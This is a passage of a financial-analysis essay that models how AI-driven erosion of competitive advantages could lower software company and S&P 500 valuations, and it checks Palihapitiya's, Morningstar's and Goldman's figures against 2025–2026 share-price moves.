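| CrowdStrike | $410 | $460 | +12% |

These estimates come from Morningstar's account of the review. Salesforce's 7% change looks small, given that Morningstar now expects the company's advantage to last perhaps half as long. The example of the invented company shows why the method produces such a small change.

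With 4% growth, the company is worth 3,200 if new investment earns 20% for ever, and 2,222 if it earns only 9% from the start. If the 20% return on new investment lasts N years, the value is

$$V = 3200 - 978 \times \left(\frac{1.04}{1.09}\right)^N$$

With a five-year forecast and a ten-year middle stage, N is 15 and the company is worth 2,717. Shortening the middle stage to five years reduces N to 10 and lowers the value by only 5%, to 2,589. Slower growth in the middle stage would lower the value a little further, so a fall of 7% is about what one would expect.

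The fall is small because Morningstar's method assumes a company keeps the profit on everything it has already built. Salesforce might earn less on new products, but it would keep its earnings from existing customers. That assumption is reasonable if AI mainly makes it harder for Salesforce to expand. If AI lets existing customers leave or demand lower prices, the first model is the better guide. In that model, shortening the advantage from 15 years to ten lowers the company's value by 10%, even though the model assumes no growth.

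A shorter middle stage alone can't explain a fall as large as Oracle's 22%. Debt may explain some of it, because Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres and lenders have to be paid before shareholders. If a business is worth 100 and owes 30, its shares are worth 70. A 10% fall in the value of the business reduces the value of the shares to 60, a loss of 14%.

### When all the cash flow can end

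Nobody knows in advance when a company will lose its advantage, so the second model replaces the known date with a yearly disruption rate, h. It also makes the much harsher assumption that all the company's cash flow stops once the advantage is lost.

Let C be next year's cash flow, g its yearly growth and r the required return. The company always receives the first year's cash. It receives the second year's only if it survives, which has a probability of 1 − h, and the third year's only if it survives twice. The value is

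$$V = \frac{C}{1+r} + \frac{C(1+g)(1-h)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{C(1+g)^2(1-h)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots$$

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − h) / (1 + r). Adding up the series gives

$$V = \frac{C}{1+r-(1+g)(1-h)} = \frac{C}{r-g+h(1+g)}$$

When h is zero, this is Gordon's formula. With no growth, the value is C / (r + h), so a 10% disruption rate has the same effect as raising the required return from 9% to 19%. The table shows value as a multiple of next year's cash flow at a required return of 9%. The last column assumes that half the cash flow survives.

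| Disruption rate | No growth, everything lost | 4% growth, everything lost | No growth, half survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 20.0 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

At high disruption rates, growth adds little to a company's value because the company probably won't survive long enough to benefit from it. At a 20% disruption rate, even growth of 10% a year raises the multiple only from 3.4 to 4.8.

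If the formula already includes h, raising r to allow for the same expected loss would count that loss twice. Raising r may be justified if AI would hit many companies at once, because diversification would then offer less protection. At a 10% disruption rate, raising r from 9% to 11% lowers the no-growth multiple from 5.3 to 4.8.

The same relationship is central to an influential theory of economic growth. *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, describes an economy in which each inventor holds a monopoly until somebody else invents something better. The value of the monopoly is its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the next invention is likely to arrive. Faster creative destruction discourages research today because inventors expect to lose their monopolies sooner, which makes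 those monopolies less valuable.

But the profit in Aghion and Howitt's formula is purely the reward for having a monopoly. It doesn't include a normal return on factories, offices or other capital. Applied to the invented company, the formula therefore covers the excess 110 and leaves the normal 90 alone:

$$V = 1000 + \frac{110}{0.09+h}$$

At a disruption rate of 20%, this gives 1,379, the same value as the company whose excess profit fades by 20% a year. For an average investor, a certain loss of a fifth of the excess profit each year is worth the same as a one-in-five chance each year of losing all that is left of it. So if software companies lost only their excess profit, a 20% disruption rate would roughly match the average fade since 1970. The rate is alarming for companies that investors had considered much safer than average, or when the normal profit disappears too.

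Morningstar's ratings show how much that second condition matters. The limit for h is 3.4% for a wide rating and 6.7% for a narrow one. If h rises from the first limit to the second, the invented company loses 10% of its value when only the excess profit is at risk, and 21% when all its cash flow is at risk.

### What determines the disruption rate

Palihapitiya chose 10%, 20% and 30% as plausible rates, but the cost of entry limits which rates can last. Under the free-entry condition, the incumbent's position can't stay worth more than K/p, the cost of entry divided by the chance of success. If each successful entrant takes over the whole position and its excess profit π, the position is worth π / (r + h). Setting the two equal gives

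$$h = \frac{\pi p}{K} - r$$

K/p is the average amount entrants spend per success, including the money lost on failures. If K/p is 1,000, an excess profit of 110 supports a disruption rate of 2%. The rate rises to 13% if K/p is 500 and 35% if it is 250. Halving entry costs from 1,000 per success would therefore be enough to make an advantage much shorter and justify a disruption rate above Palihapitiya's minimum.

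A 10% rate requires entrants to spend about 580 for each success, or a little over five years of excess profit. That figure seems too high for a screen recorder that someone could rebuild in a weekend. It may be far too low for a bank's core accounting system, since an entrant could take years to get certified and still find that no bank will switch.

Crowding among entrants can still cancel the effect, since h doesn't change if p falls in the same proportion as K. The formula also assumes that a successful entrant replaces the incumbent and charges the same prices. If the two compete on price instead, both earn less excess profit, and fewer firms will want to enter.

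### Checking Palihapitiya's multiples

Palihapitiya starts with the yield of about 4.5% on a safe government bond and adds 4 to 5 percentage points for the risk of owning shares. In *The Collapse Of Terminal Value*, he concludes that a stable company with no growth is worth 10 to 12 times its free cash flow, a range that includes the 11.1 in the table. He then converts each disruption rate into an expected lifespan and values a fixed annuity, which is a series of equal yearly payments, lasting that many years. For example, a 20% rate implies an expected life of five years, and five yearly payments of 1 are worth 3.9 at a 9% discount rate.

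| Disruption rate | Expected life | Palihapitiya's multiple | Exact multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 5 years | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 2.8 | 2.6 |

His shortcut slightly overstates the value because a company's lifespan varies around the average, and late payments are worth less than early ones. Suppose a company is equally likely to last two years or eight. Its expected life is five years, but two payments are worth 1.8 and eight are worth 5.5, for an average of 3.6. That is less than five payments are worth, because the three years gained if the company lasts eight years come later than the three lost if it lasts only two.

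This error overstates the companies' value, so correcting it would make Palihapitiya's scenario a little worse. Adding 4% growth to the exact formula raises the multiples by about as much as the error does, to 6.5, 3.9 and 2.8. His multiples are therefore about right for a company that grows modestly until it fails.

Palihapitiya's assumption that nothing is left after disruption matters much more. If half the cash flow survives, a company with a 20% disruption rate is worth 7.3 times its cash flow instead of 3.4. The safe half contributes 5.6 (half of 11.1) and the half at risk contributes 1.7. The threat of AI would then remove about a third of the company's value, compared with more than two-thirds under his assumption.

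Some companies lose nearly everything. New York taxi medallions lost more than 90% of their price, and Chegg's revenue fell 40% in a year. At a 9% discount rate, a company whose cash flow was certain to shrink by 40% a year would be worth 1 / (0.09 + 0.40), or about twice its next year's cash flow. But Stack Overflow roughly doubled its revenue while the number of new questions on its site fell almost to zero. Using the same survival share for all companies would therefore be wrong for most of them.

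A company's value after its advantage ends also depends on what a rival would have to spend to rebuild its assets. In the first model, the invented company's 1,000 of capital goes on earning 90 a year after that point, which is right if a rival still has to spend 1,000 to compete. If AI lets a rival build the same thing for 100, competition will push earnings down to 9 a year. A company with ten years of protection left would then be worth 1,326 instead of 1,706. If it earned nothing after year ten, it would be worth 1,284, about 3% less than 1,326.

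The harsh model can therefore be fairly accurate for a company whose capital is mostly code, if that code is cheap to rebuild. It is less accurate for a company that has spent its money on data centres, customer support or regulatory approval, which AI doesn't make much cheaper to replace. Morningstar's calculation also calls for caution, because the profits on past investment that it treats as protected may depend on how much that investment would cost to repeat.

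### When the danger is temporary or uncertain

Palihapitiya's multiples also require the disruption rate to stay high forever, which he himself doesn't expect. If the risk of disruption were 20% in each of the next five years and zero after that, a company with no growth and no value after disruption would be worth 5.1 times its cash flow.

That is still less than half of 11.1, because the company has only a 33% chance of surviving all five years. But it is 50% more than the 3.4 that investors would pay if they expected the danger to last. A company that survived would be worth 11.1 again, so its price would more than double.

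Uncertainty about the disruption rate can make a company worth more. Suppose investors think the rate is equally likely to be zero or 20%. The company is worth 11.1 times cash flow if the rate is zero and 3.4 times if it is 20%, so its average value is 7.3 times cash flow. Using the average rate of 10% would give only 5.3 times, because it understates the value of the chance that the company is safe and will produce cash for decades.

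Morningstar downgraded some software companies mainly because their future had become harder to predict. If investors can't tell which of these companies AI will harm, they shouldn't value each one as though it faced the average danger. They also have a reason to wait for evidence, since each year that a company's customers stay makes it more likely that the company is safe. But one year is weak evidence when many of those customers have signed three- or five-year contracts.

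### Why expensive shares are the most exposed

A small increase in the disruption rate lowers a company's value by a larger percentage when its multiple is high. Raising the rate from zero to a 1% yearly chance of losing everything cuts the value of a company with no growth by 10%, from 11.1 times its cash flow to 10. A company growing by 4% a year loses 17% of its value, which falls from 20 times its cash flow to 16.6. The faster-growing company loses more because more of its value comes from later years, which it might not reach.

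Salesforce's old multiple of 35, which implied growth of about 6% a year forever, was even more fragile. A disruption rate of 1% a year would have lowered the multiple to about 25.5, a loss of 27%, even if no customers had left yet. An investor who considered a 1% chance of disruption over the next year negligible could still have had good reason to sell at the old price.

If investors expect the company to grow by 3% instead of 4%, its multiple falls from 20 to 16.7, almost exactly as much as with a 1% disruption rate. An analyst therefore can't tell from the share price alone whether investors fear slower growth or disruption. Shares in a company that is likely to keep its customers but has fewer seats to sell them could fall as much as shares in one that might lose its whole business.

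In April 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that one percentage point less long-term growth would cut the combined enterprise value of the S&P 500 companies by about 15%, Siddarth S reports in *AI disruption puts focus on long-term value of US equities*. Enterprise value is the value of the whole business, including the part that belongs to lenders. The loss would be about 29% for fast-growing companies and about 10% for slow-growing ones.

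Those figures are plausible, given how much of each kind of company's value comes from the distant future. According to GMT Eight's *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* (2026), Goldman put terminal value at about 84% of enterprise value for fast-growing companies, 72% for the S&P 500 and 59% for slow-growing companies. If the lower growth begins only after year ten, the 15% loss for the S&P 500 equals about a fifth of its terminal value, and the 29% loss for fast-growing companies equals about a third of theirs.

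In Gordon's formula, reducing growth by one percentage point lowers the value by a fifth when the required return is about four points above the growth rate, and by a third when the gap is about two points. So Goldman's estimates for fast growers depend on a very small gap between two numbers that nobody can measure precisely. If the true gap were three points instead of two, the same company's terminal value would be a third lower even without any threat from AI.

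Goldman also found that long-term growth expectations explain differences between companies' price-to-earnings multiples better than recent earnings growth or financial strength does. Companies with expected growth one standard deviation above average had multiples about four points higher. This evidence is weaker than it looks because analysts usually calculate implied growth from the share price, so a company with a high multiple will tend to have high implied growth.

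Since 1990, near-term expectations have explained about three times as much of the quarter-to-quarter movement in multiples as long-term ones. Investors don't normally rethink the distant future every few months, so a sudden fall in response to an AI product is unusual. Companies also tell them little about that future. Only 5% of S&P 500 companies had recently discussed financial measures more than five years ahead on their results calls, and most of those were utilities or property companies.

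### What a large terminal value can't prove

Goldman estimated that terminal value made up about 75% of the S&P 500's equity value, close to a 25-year high. Not all of that 75% depends on moats. Even for a business with no growth, 42% of its value comes from cash flows after year ten at a required return of 9%, because it is expected to keep operating.

Terminal value can make up most of a company's value even if the company has no moat. Suppose a company has 1,000 of capital and earns 70 in the first year, exactly the 7% return its investors require. To grow by 4% a year, it has to reinvest 40 of that, which leaves a free cash flow of 30. Its value is 30 / (0.07 − 0.04), or 1,000, the same as its capital, so investors are paying nothing for an advantage. Yet 75% of that value comes from cash flow after year ten.

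Terminal value's share is high because the company gives up cash now to have more later. Another company might earn large excess returns for the next eight years and then close, so its terminal value would be zero. To find out how much investors are paying for a moat, one has to compare a company's earnings with the capital it uses, as the first model does, and not just look at when the cash arrives.

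A high terminal value is still hard to reconcile with Palihapitiya's disruption rates. At a required return of 9%, a company with no growth and a 10% yearly chance of losing everything gets only 15% of its value from cash flow after year ten. If the yearly chance is 20%, the share is less than 5%. Even at the 10% rate, cash flow would have to grow by almost 18% a year forever to raise the share to 75%. Investors in April 2026 evidently expected most large American companies to operate profitably well beyond the next decade, though they may have expected many of them to earn only a normal return.

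## What eroding advantages would do to the stock market as a whole

The disruption-rate formula values a single company. In *The Collapse Of Terminal Value*, Palihapitiya applies the same reasoning to every company in the S&P 500 and concludes that about three quarters of the index's value would disappear. Applying it to the whole index requires a further assumption, because the profit one company loses may go to another, and the same shareholders may own both.

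### How a multiple of five becomes $14 trillion

Palihapitiya puts the market value of the S&P 500 at about $58 trillion and its yearly free cash flow at $2.8 trillion, a multiple of about 21. He then applies a multiple of 5, from the middle of his range of 2 to 7, and gets a market value of $14 trillion. By his figures, that would be a loss of $44 trillion, compared with around $10 trillion at the worst of the 2008 financial crisis.

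Much of that fall comes from assuming no growth. At 11 times cash flow, the middle of Palihapitiya's range for a secure company with no growth, the index would be worth $31 trillion, 47% less than its price, even if AI harmed no companies. If investors require a 9% return, the index's actual price implies that cash flow will grow by about 4.2% a year forever. The table shows what the index would be worth with and without that growth if companies lose all their cash flow when they are disrupted.

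| Yearly disruption rate | Value with no growth | Value with 4.2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31 trillion | $58 trillion |
| 1% | $28 trillion | $48 trillion |
| 5% | $20 trillion | $28 trillion |
| 10% | $15 trillion | $18 trillion |

If every company faced a 10% rate, including growth in the calculation would add only about $3 trillion, so Palihapitiya's conclusion doesn't depend on leaving it out. Growth matters far more at a 1% rate, where the index loses 18% of its value if growth continues and 52% if it doesn't.

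Palihapitiya also mentions a milder case, in which terminal values shrink by 30% or 40%. Goldman estimated that terminal value made up about 75% of the index's value, so the index would lose 22% to 30%, or $13 trillion to $17 trillion.

In all these figures, cash flow that a company loses is also lost to the index. If each company instead faces a 10% disruption rate but half of the lost cash flow goes to other companies in the index, the index loses only 5% a year, and with growth it is worth $28 trillion instead of $18 trillion. If nine tenths goes to other companies in the index, the index loses 1% a year and is worth $48 trillion.

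### Where the lost profit goes

Suppose listed software companies make a profit of 100 a year selling to other listed companies, which make a profit of 100 a year selling to consumers. AI then cuts the software companies' profit by 60.

| What happens to the 60 | Profit of listed companies | Profit of all companies | Gain to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Business customers pay less for software and keep the saving | 200 | 200 | 0 |
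| A listed chip maker collects it | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Unlisted rivals or AI developers collect it | 140 | 200 | 0 |
| Business customers pass the saving on through lower prices | 140 | 140 | 60 |

Total profit falls only in the last row. More generally, it falls when prices drop by more than costs do. If AI had also cut the software companies' own costs by 60, they could have lowered their prices by 60 without losing any profit. Companies can also gain at the expense of their employees, by replacing them with cheaper AI.

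Business customers can keep the saving for long only if they have moats of their own, so the last row becomes more likely as AI erodes moats more widely. Palihapitiya's scenario, in which no company has a lasting advantage, therefore leaves listed companies least able to gain what other listed companies lose.

Consumers have received nearly all the gains from past innovation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured around 7% at first, and he judged that competition removed about a fifth of that profit each year. These figures are consistent with the models used to value single companies. At a 9% required return, a profit that shrinks by a fifth each year is worth 31% as much as a permanent one (0.09 / 0.29), and 31% of 7%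 is 2.2%.

Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return, and total American profits grew greatly over those decades because the economy grew. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that AI will create large, lasting excess returns for the companies that develop it. It is much weaker evidence that total profit will fall, because innovators can keep little of a new benefit even if other companies earn as much as before.

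The market's value can also fall while listed profit stays at 200. Suppose investors paid 25 times the software companies' profits because they expected those profits to last, but will pay only 12 times their customers' savings because rivals will soon compete those away. If 60 of profit moves from the software companies to their customers, the value of that profit falls from 1,500 to 720.

### Why today's shareholders can lose when total profit doesn't

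In the table's fourth row, companies earn as much in total as before, but owners of listed shares lose 60. They can't avoid this loss by holding every share on the market, because the companies that gain are unlisted or don't exist yet.

Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) call this danger displacement risk in *Displacement risk and asset returns*. In their model, innovation tends to reduce existing companies' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable, while much of the gain goes to later generations. Today's investors would like to insure themselves by buying part of that gain in advance, but they can't contract with people who have yet to start a company. They therefore demand a higher return for owning existing shares, which lowers the price of those shares.

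A later paper measures how much existing owners lose to newcomers. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, separate the growth of all companies' dividends from the growth an existing shareholder receives:

$$g_{\text{existing}} = g_{\text{all}} - u$$

Here u is the share of profits that shifts to new companies each year. Suppose total dividends rise from 100 to 105, but new companies pay 3 of the 105. Existing companies pay the other 102, so their owners' income grows by 2% instead of 5%. To buy shares in the new companies, an investor has to sell some shares in existing companies.

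Gârleanu and colleagues found that dividends per share of the S&P 500 had grown about two percentage points a year more slowly than total American dividends, largely because new companies kept joining the index. After 30 years, a gap of that size leaves a shareholder's income at about 55% of what it would otherwise have been. Shareholders still did well over the period, because growth in total dividends more than offset the dilution from new companies.

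The market's price already reflects displacement at its usual pace, so AI threatens it only by making displacement faster. An extra percentage point of displacement a year would have about the same effect as the table's 1% disruption rate, lowering the index's value from $58 trillion to about $48 trillion. Investors could also require a higher return. Gârleanu and colleagues attribute about a third of the equity premium, the extra return investors earn on shares over safe assets, to displacement risk, though they say their estimates are not very precise. If fear of AI raised the required return from 9% to 10%, that alone would lower the index's multiple from about 21 to 17.

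OpenAI and Anthropic show how this can happen. In spring 2026 investors valued each at hundreds of billions of dollars, though neither was listed on a stock exchange. But Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet owned stakes in one or the other, so index investors had some share in their success.

### AI shares as insurance

People who might lose income to AI have a reason to own shares that would gain from it. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, uses this idea to explain why AI shares might be expensive. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from an outline.

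The model's "singularity" is a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, and other companies' dividends to 1.2 times. Given the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after this drop in consumption. The household will therefore pay a lot for the shares that do best then, much as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

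| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, as a multiple of dividends | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The premium on AI shares shrinks if the singularity might kill everyone, because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance the shares provide. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares would trade at 20.5 times dividends if one in five singularities killed everyone, compared with 26.5 times if none did.

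In Chen's model, the threat of AI raises the price of every share, the opposite of Palihapitiya's result. This is because the model assumes that listed companies' dividends always equal the whole economy's consumption, so unlisted companies can never take profit from listed companies as a group. The model can therefore explain why AI shares might cost more than others, but it can't show whether the market would survive widespread displacement. If companies that don't exist yet captured most of the gains, today's AI shares would be poor insurance against that displacement.

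The evidence for an insurance premium is also weak. Chen notes that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but accepts that faster profit growth explains some of this. Goldman Sachs' *US Stocks Are Forecast to Rise 6% in 2026* (April 2026) reported that uncertainty about AI had lowered valuations across much of the market, including for the giant technology companies building the data centres. If investors were paying extra for these companies as insurance, other worries had a larger effect on their valuations.

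### What happened before the computer boom

A new technology may have cut the value of the whole market once before. American companies' market value fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed low for a decade, according to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000). The S&P 500's price-earnings ratio dropped from 19.5 to 7.5 in two years, which is close to the collapse Palihapitiya imagines.

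*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that investors realised information technology would displace existing companies before the companies that would profit from it were on the market. Microsoft, for example, listed only in 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, but companies already trading in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. In the model from *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001), share prices fall as soon as investors foresee the new companies, long before those companies take any business.

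Jovanovic disputes the usual explanation for the 1973–74 crash, the jump in oil prices. He says shares in industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others, while shares in industries that relied heavily on information technology did worst. An oil shock should also hurt current profits more than distant ones, which would raise the ratio of prices to profits instead of lowering it.

Information technology probably explains some of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. The decline began in 1968, three years before Intel sold its first microprocessor, and investors in 1973 would have needed remarkable foresight to price in the personal computer. Inflation and interest rates were also rising.

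Jovanovic's figures also give a rough idea of how quickly a major technology displaces older companies. Companies that listed before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share of the stock market each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. If AI raised the disruption rate of today's index by the same 1.2 percentage points, the index's value would fall by about 21%, to $46 trillion. This may overstate the damage, because an old company's share of the market shrinks whenever newer ones grow faster, even if its own profits are rising.

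Companies that replaced older ones have often lasted. Those that joined the stock market in the 1920s, when electricity and cars were spreading, were together still worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998. This fits poorly with Palihapitiya's idea that each winner will soon lose to the next, although AI may be improving faster than electricity did.

### Whether a crash would undo itself

Palihapitiya expects a crash to reverse itself by cutting off the investment that drives AI. But the largest cloud companies don't depend on selling shares to pay for data centres. In April their planned spending for 2026 was $670 billion, which Goldman put at more than 90% of their expected cash flow. A lower share price wouldn't reduce that cash flow. By late May, however, forecasts for their spending had reached $754 billion for 2026 and $905 billion for 2027. They may therefore need to borrow more, and lenders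 also care whether profits will last.

A higher risk of disruption also affects short-lived equipment less than long-lived assets. Suppose a company spends 100 and requires a 9% return. Equipment that lasts five years has to bring in about 26 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year of losing all the remaining income, it has to bring in 31, or 20% more. With the same risk, a power plant that lasts 15 years would have to bring in 20 a year instead of 12, about 62% more. AI chips are closer to the five-year equipment, so a crash would probably discourage new power plants before new chips.

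AI developers that rely on outside investors are more vulnerable, and Palihapitiya expects venture capital to more or less stop in his scenario. But he suggests that governments with plenty of savings or borrowing power, such as China, Norway and the Gulf states, could pay for long projects that private investors avoid. If they did, AI would keep improving and nothing would restore companies' moats, which weakens his argument.

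If investors expected a recovery, the initial crash would also be smaller. Suppose the disruption rate is 10% for five years and then drops to zero, while the surviving cash flow grows by 4.2% a year. The index would be worth about $37 trillion, twice as much as if the disruption were permanent. That would still be a 36% fall, which might not be enough to stop the AI investment that caused it.

### An index rising on earnings

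Two months after Palihapitiya's post, profits were growing quickly. Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026) said on 28 May that the year's rally had come entirely from higher profits, not higher multiples. It forecast that earnings per share would rise 24% to $340 in 2026 and another 13% in 2027. The index traded at about 21 times expected earnings, a higher multiple than it had for about 88% of the previous 40 years.

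That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was already destroying more profit than it created. But Goldman expected about half of the earnings growth to come from companies that benefit from AI infrastructure spending, and accounting rules make this spending look better at first than it may turn out to be.

Suppose a cloud company buys chips for 100 from a supplier that keeps 56 of it as profit, the same share as Nvidia. The supplier reports the 56 immediately, while the cloud company spreads the cost over five years, at 20 a year. Their combined profit is 36 higher in the first year than it would have been without the purchase, even if nobody has paid to use the chips yet. It is then 20 lower in each of the next four years unless customers start paying. Their combined free cash flow is 44 lower in the first year because the cloud company paid the 100 at once. Cash flow, which Palihapitiya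 uses, and earnings, which Goldman uses, can therefore move in opposite directions during a building boom.

Ben Snider, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, accepted that the spending would pay off only if the businesses using AI became productive enough to justify it. He expected that to take time. Goldman forecast that productivity gains from AI would add just 0.4 percentage points to earnings growth in 2026 and 1.5 points in 2027.

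By November Goldman expected earnings to grow 36% in 2026 and 11% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026). Its S&P 500 target of 8,700 implied a gain of 14%, so the index was then at about 7,630, only about 1% higher than in late May. If the 36% starts from the same 2025 earnings as the May forecast, expected earnings for 2026 had risen by about 10%, to $373, and the price had fallen from roughly 22 times 2026 earnings to 20. TMTPost's *高盛：2027年末标普500指数看至8700点，看好美国、日本股市* also reports that Goldman saw lower valuations, with a sharp drop in technology.

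Investors were paying somewhat less for each dollar of profit. This is consistent with more doubt about how long profits will last, but higher interest rates or fear that the building boom would end would have the same effect. Goldman's forecasts cover only the next year or two, so rising earnings can't disprove a scenario about profits in year ten. But a multiple of 20 is still four times Palihapitiya's, and almost twice the multiple he would pay for a company that AI could never threaten but that would never grow.

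## What share prices did in 2025 and 2026, and why

In early February 2026 the S&P 500 was close to a record high. *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) reports that software shares were doing worse against the wider market than at any time since the 2008 financial crisis. Many investors at the time gave the obvious explanation, fear of AI, but software shares had also been expensive and the companies' growth had slowed. By October the shares had recovered much of the loss.

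### The fall from October to April

The S&P 500 software and services index peaked in late October 2025. By 17 February 2026 it was 26.8% below that high, while the median of its 30 companies was 37.6% below its own high, according to *StarMine Spotlight (#006)*, a note from the data company LSEG (Dhillon, 2026). The index can differ this much from a typical company because Microsoft makes up roughly 55% of its value.

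The index had lost $2 trillion by mid-February, about half of it in two weeks, according to iTiger's *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI*. Investors blamed Anthropic's release of plug-ins that handle legal, sales, marketing and data analysis tasks in Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The index fell nearly 4% on 3 February, and by the next day it had fallen for six sessions in a row, losing about $830 billion, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

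The plug-ins can't explain all of the $830 billion loss. The six sessions go back to 28 January, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that Microsoft alone lost $357 billion in one day that week after its cloud growth slowed. That was more than two-fifths of the total, and it came before investors reacted to the plug-ins.

The selling soon spread to private lenders, property brokers, data companies and insurers. Shares in financial services firms fell on 6 February, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and promoted it for financial research (Fortune, 2026). By 12 February investors were also selling shares in wealth managers and transport companies (Dikshit and Agarwal, *Tech, software rout drags Wall Street lower*).

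The software index fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). If half of the fall to mid-February happened before the rout, then in late January the index was already about 13% below its peak. A further fall of 26% would put the April low about 36% below the peak.

### The recovery and the falls since October

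The recovery began in May. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software ETF, which holds a broader group of software shares, rose 21% that month, its best month since October 2001, according to *Software stocks wrap up best month since 2001*. In August, Salesforce rose 22% in a week and Workday rose nearly 28% over the month (Schwab Network). On 6 October, the S&P index reached its highest level since November 2025, after its largest quarterly gain since 2020.

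ServiceNow's shares fell sharply in late October after a cautious forecast. Salesforce's shares fell 9.45% on 17 November, although the company had announced nothing, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). They fell about another 10% in December after its results. But chip makers led November's fall in technology shares, and software as a whole held up better. By 26 November the S&P 500's software and chip indices were both slightly down for the year, according to a *Financial Times* article by Herbert (2026), which the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic.

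Individual software companies had very different years:

| Company | What it sells | Change in share price, January to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +72% |
| Salesforce | Software for managing customers | down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design software | down more than 30% |
| ServiceNow | Software for internal services | −43% |
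| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | −58% |

In March, Morningstar raised CrowdStrike's moat rating and lowered those of Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow. By the end of the year, investors ranked the companies similarly. Moats may not fully explain that ranking, because AI-assisted attacks also increased demand for security.

### Lower multiples, not lower earnings

A share's forward multiple is its price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months, so its price equals the multiple times those expected earnings. From late October to mid-February, the average forward multiple in the S&P index fell from 32.6 to 22.7. These figures imply a fall of 30%, although Dhillon gives it as 25%. The index fell by only 26.8%, so expected earnings must have risen by about 5% (0.732 / 0.696). The 5% is approximate because an average across companies isn't the same as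 the multiple of the whole index, but Dhillon also found that earnings forecasts were at a record high.

UBS reports that software's forward multiple fell from 35 in 2025 to 26, while analysts' estimates stayed stable. Software shares were down 14% for the year when 22V Research did its calculation, and it attributed the entire decline to lower multiples.

Multiples also account for most of the recovery. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast for 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, which made expected earnings about 6% higher. By October the index had passed its late-January level, which required a rise of at least 35% from its low. Better forecasts for 2026 therefore explain about a fifth of the gain. Some of the rest would have come anyway as the larger profits expected in 2027 drew closer.

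Analysts were becoming less positive about software in August, even as shares in Salesforce and Workday were rising fast. *S&P 500 Q2 Earnings Insight* (Dhillon, 2026) gives the iShares software fund 59 out of 100 on a score based on analysts' revisions, down from the start of the earnings season. A similar fund of chip makers scored 89.

A fear that profits won't last would explain why share prices fell while analysts' forecasts held steady, because it lowers the value investors place on profits in the years after those forecasts end. Citi strategist Scott Chronert described the long-term problem for software as "terminal value contraction", according to iTiger.

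A lower multiple has several possible causes. If earnings are treated as cash flow and investors require a return of 9% a year, a multiple of 32.6 implies growth of 5.9% a year for ever. Any one of the following changes would reduce the multiple to 22.7.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing all cash flow | 0 | 1.3% |
| Long-run growth | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Required return | 9% | 10.3% |

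Only the change in the top row reflects a fear that the company will lose its business altogether. Growth could slow because AI reduces the number of seats customers buy, or because most potential customers already have the software.

Dhillon also suggested in February that investors may have expected companies to lower their forecasts soon, and that analysts hadn't yet adjusted for this. In that case, investors would have been worried about the next year or two rather than the distant future. This explanation looks less likely now because forecasts for 2026 have risen.

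Loan prices give a rough way to separate the two worries. A lender needs the borrower to survive only until it repays the loan, while a shareholder is also paying for profits decades away. Loans to software companies lost value along with the companies' shares in early February (Fortune). In March, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that listed lending funds with high exposure to software had underperformed those with low exposure by about five percentage points since October.

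By July the lenders looked calmer. A later BIS study, *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), found that AI had not yet affected the $115 billion these funds had lent to software firms, and that neither the funds nor their shareholders were pricing software exposure differently. These findings are more consistent with fear about the distant future than with fear of imminent failures. They are also consistent with shareholders having been too pessimistic.

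### Other explanations for the fall

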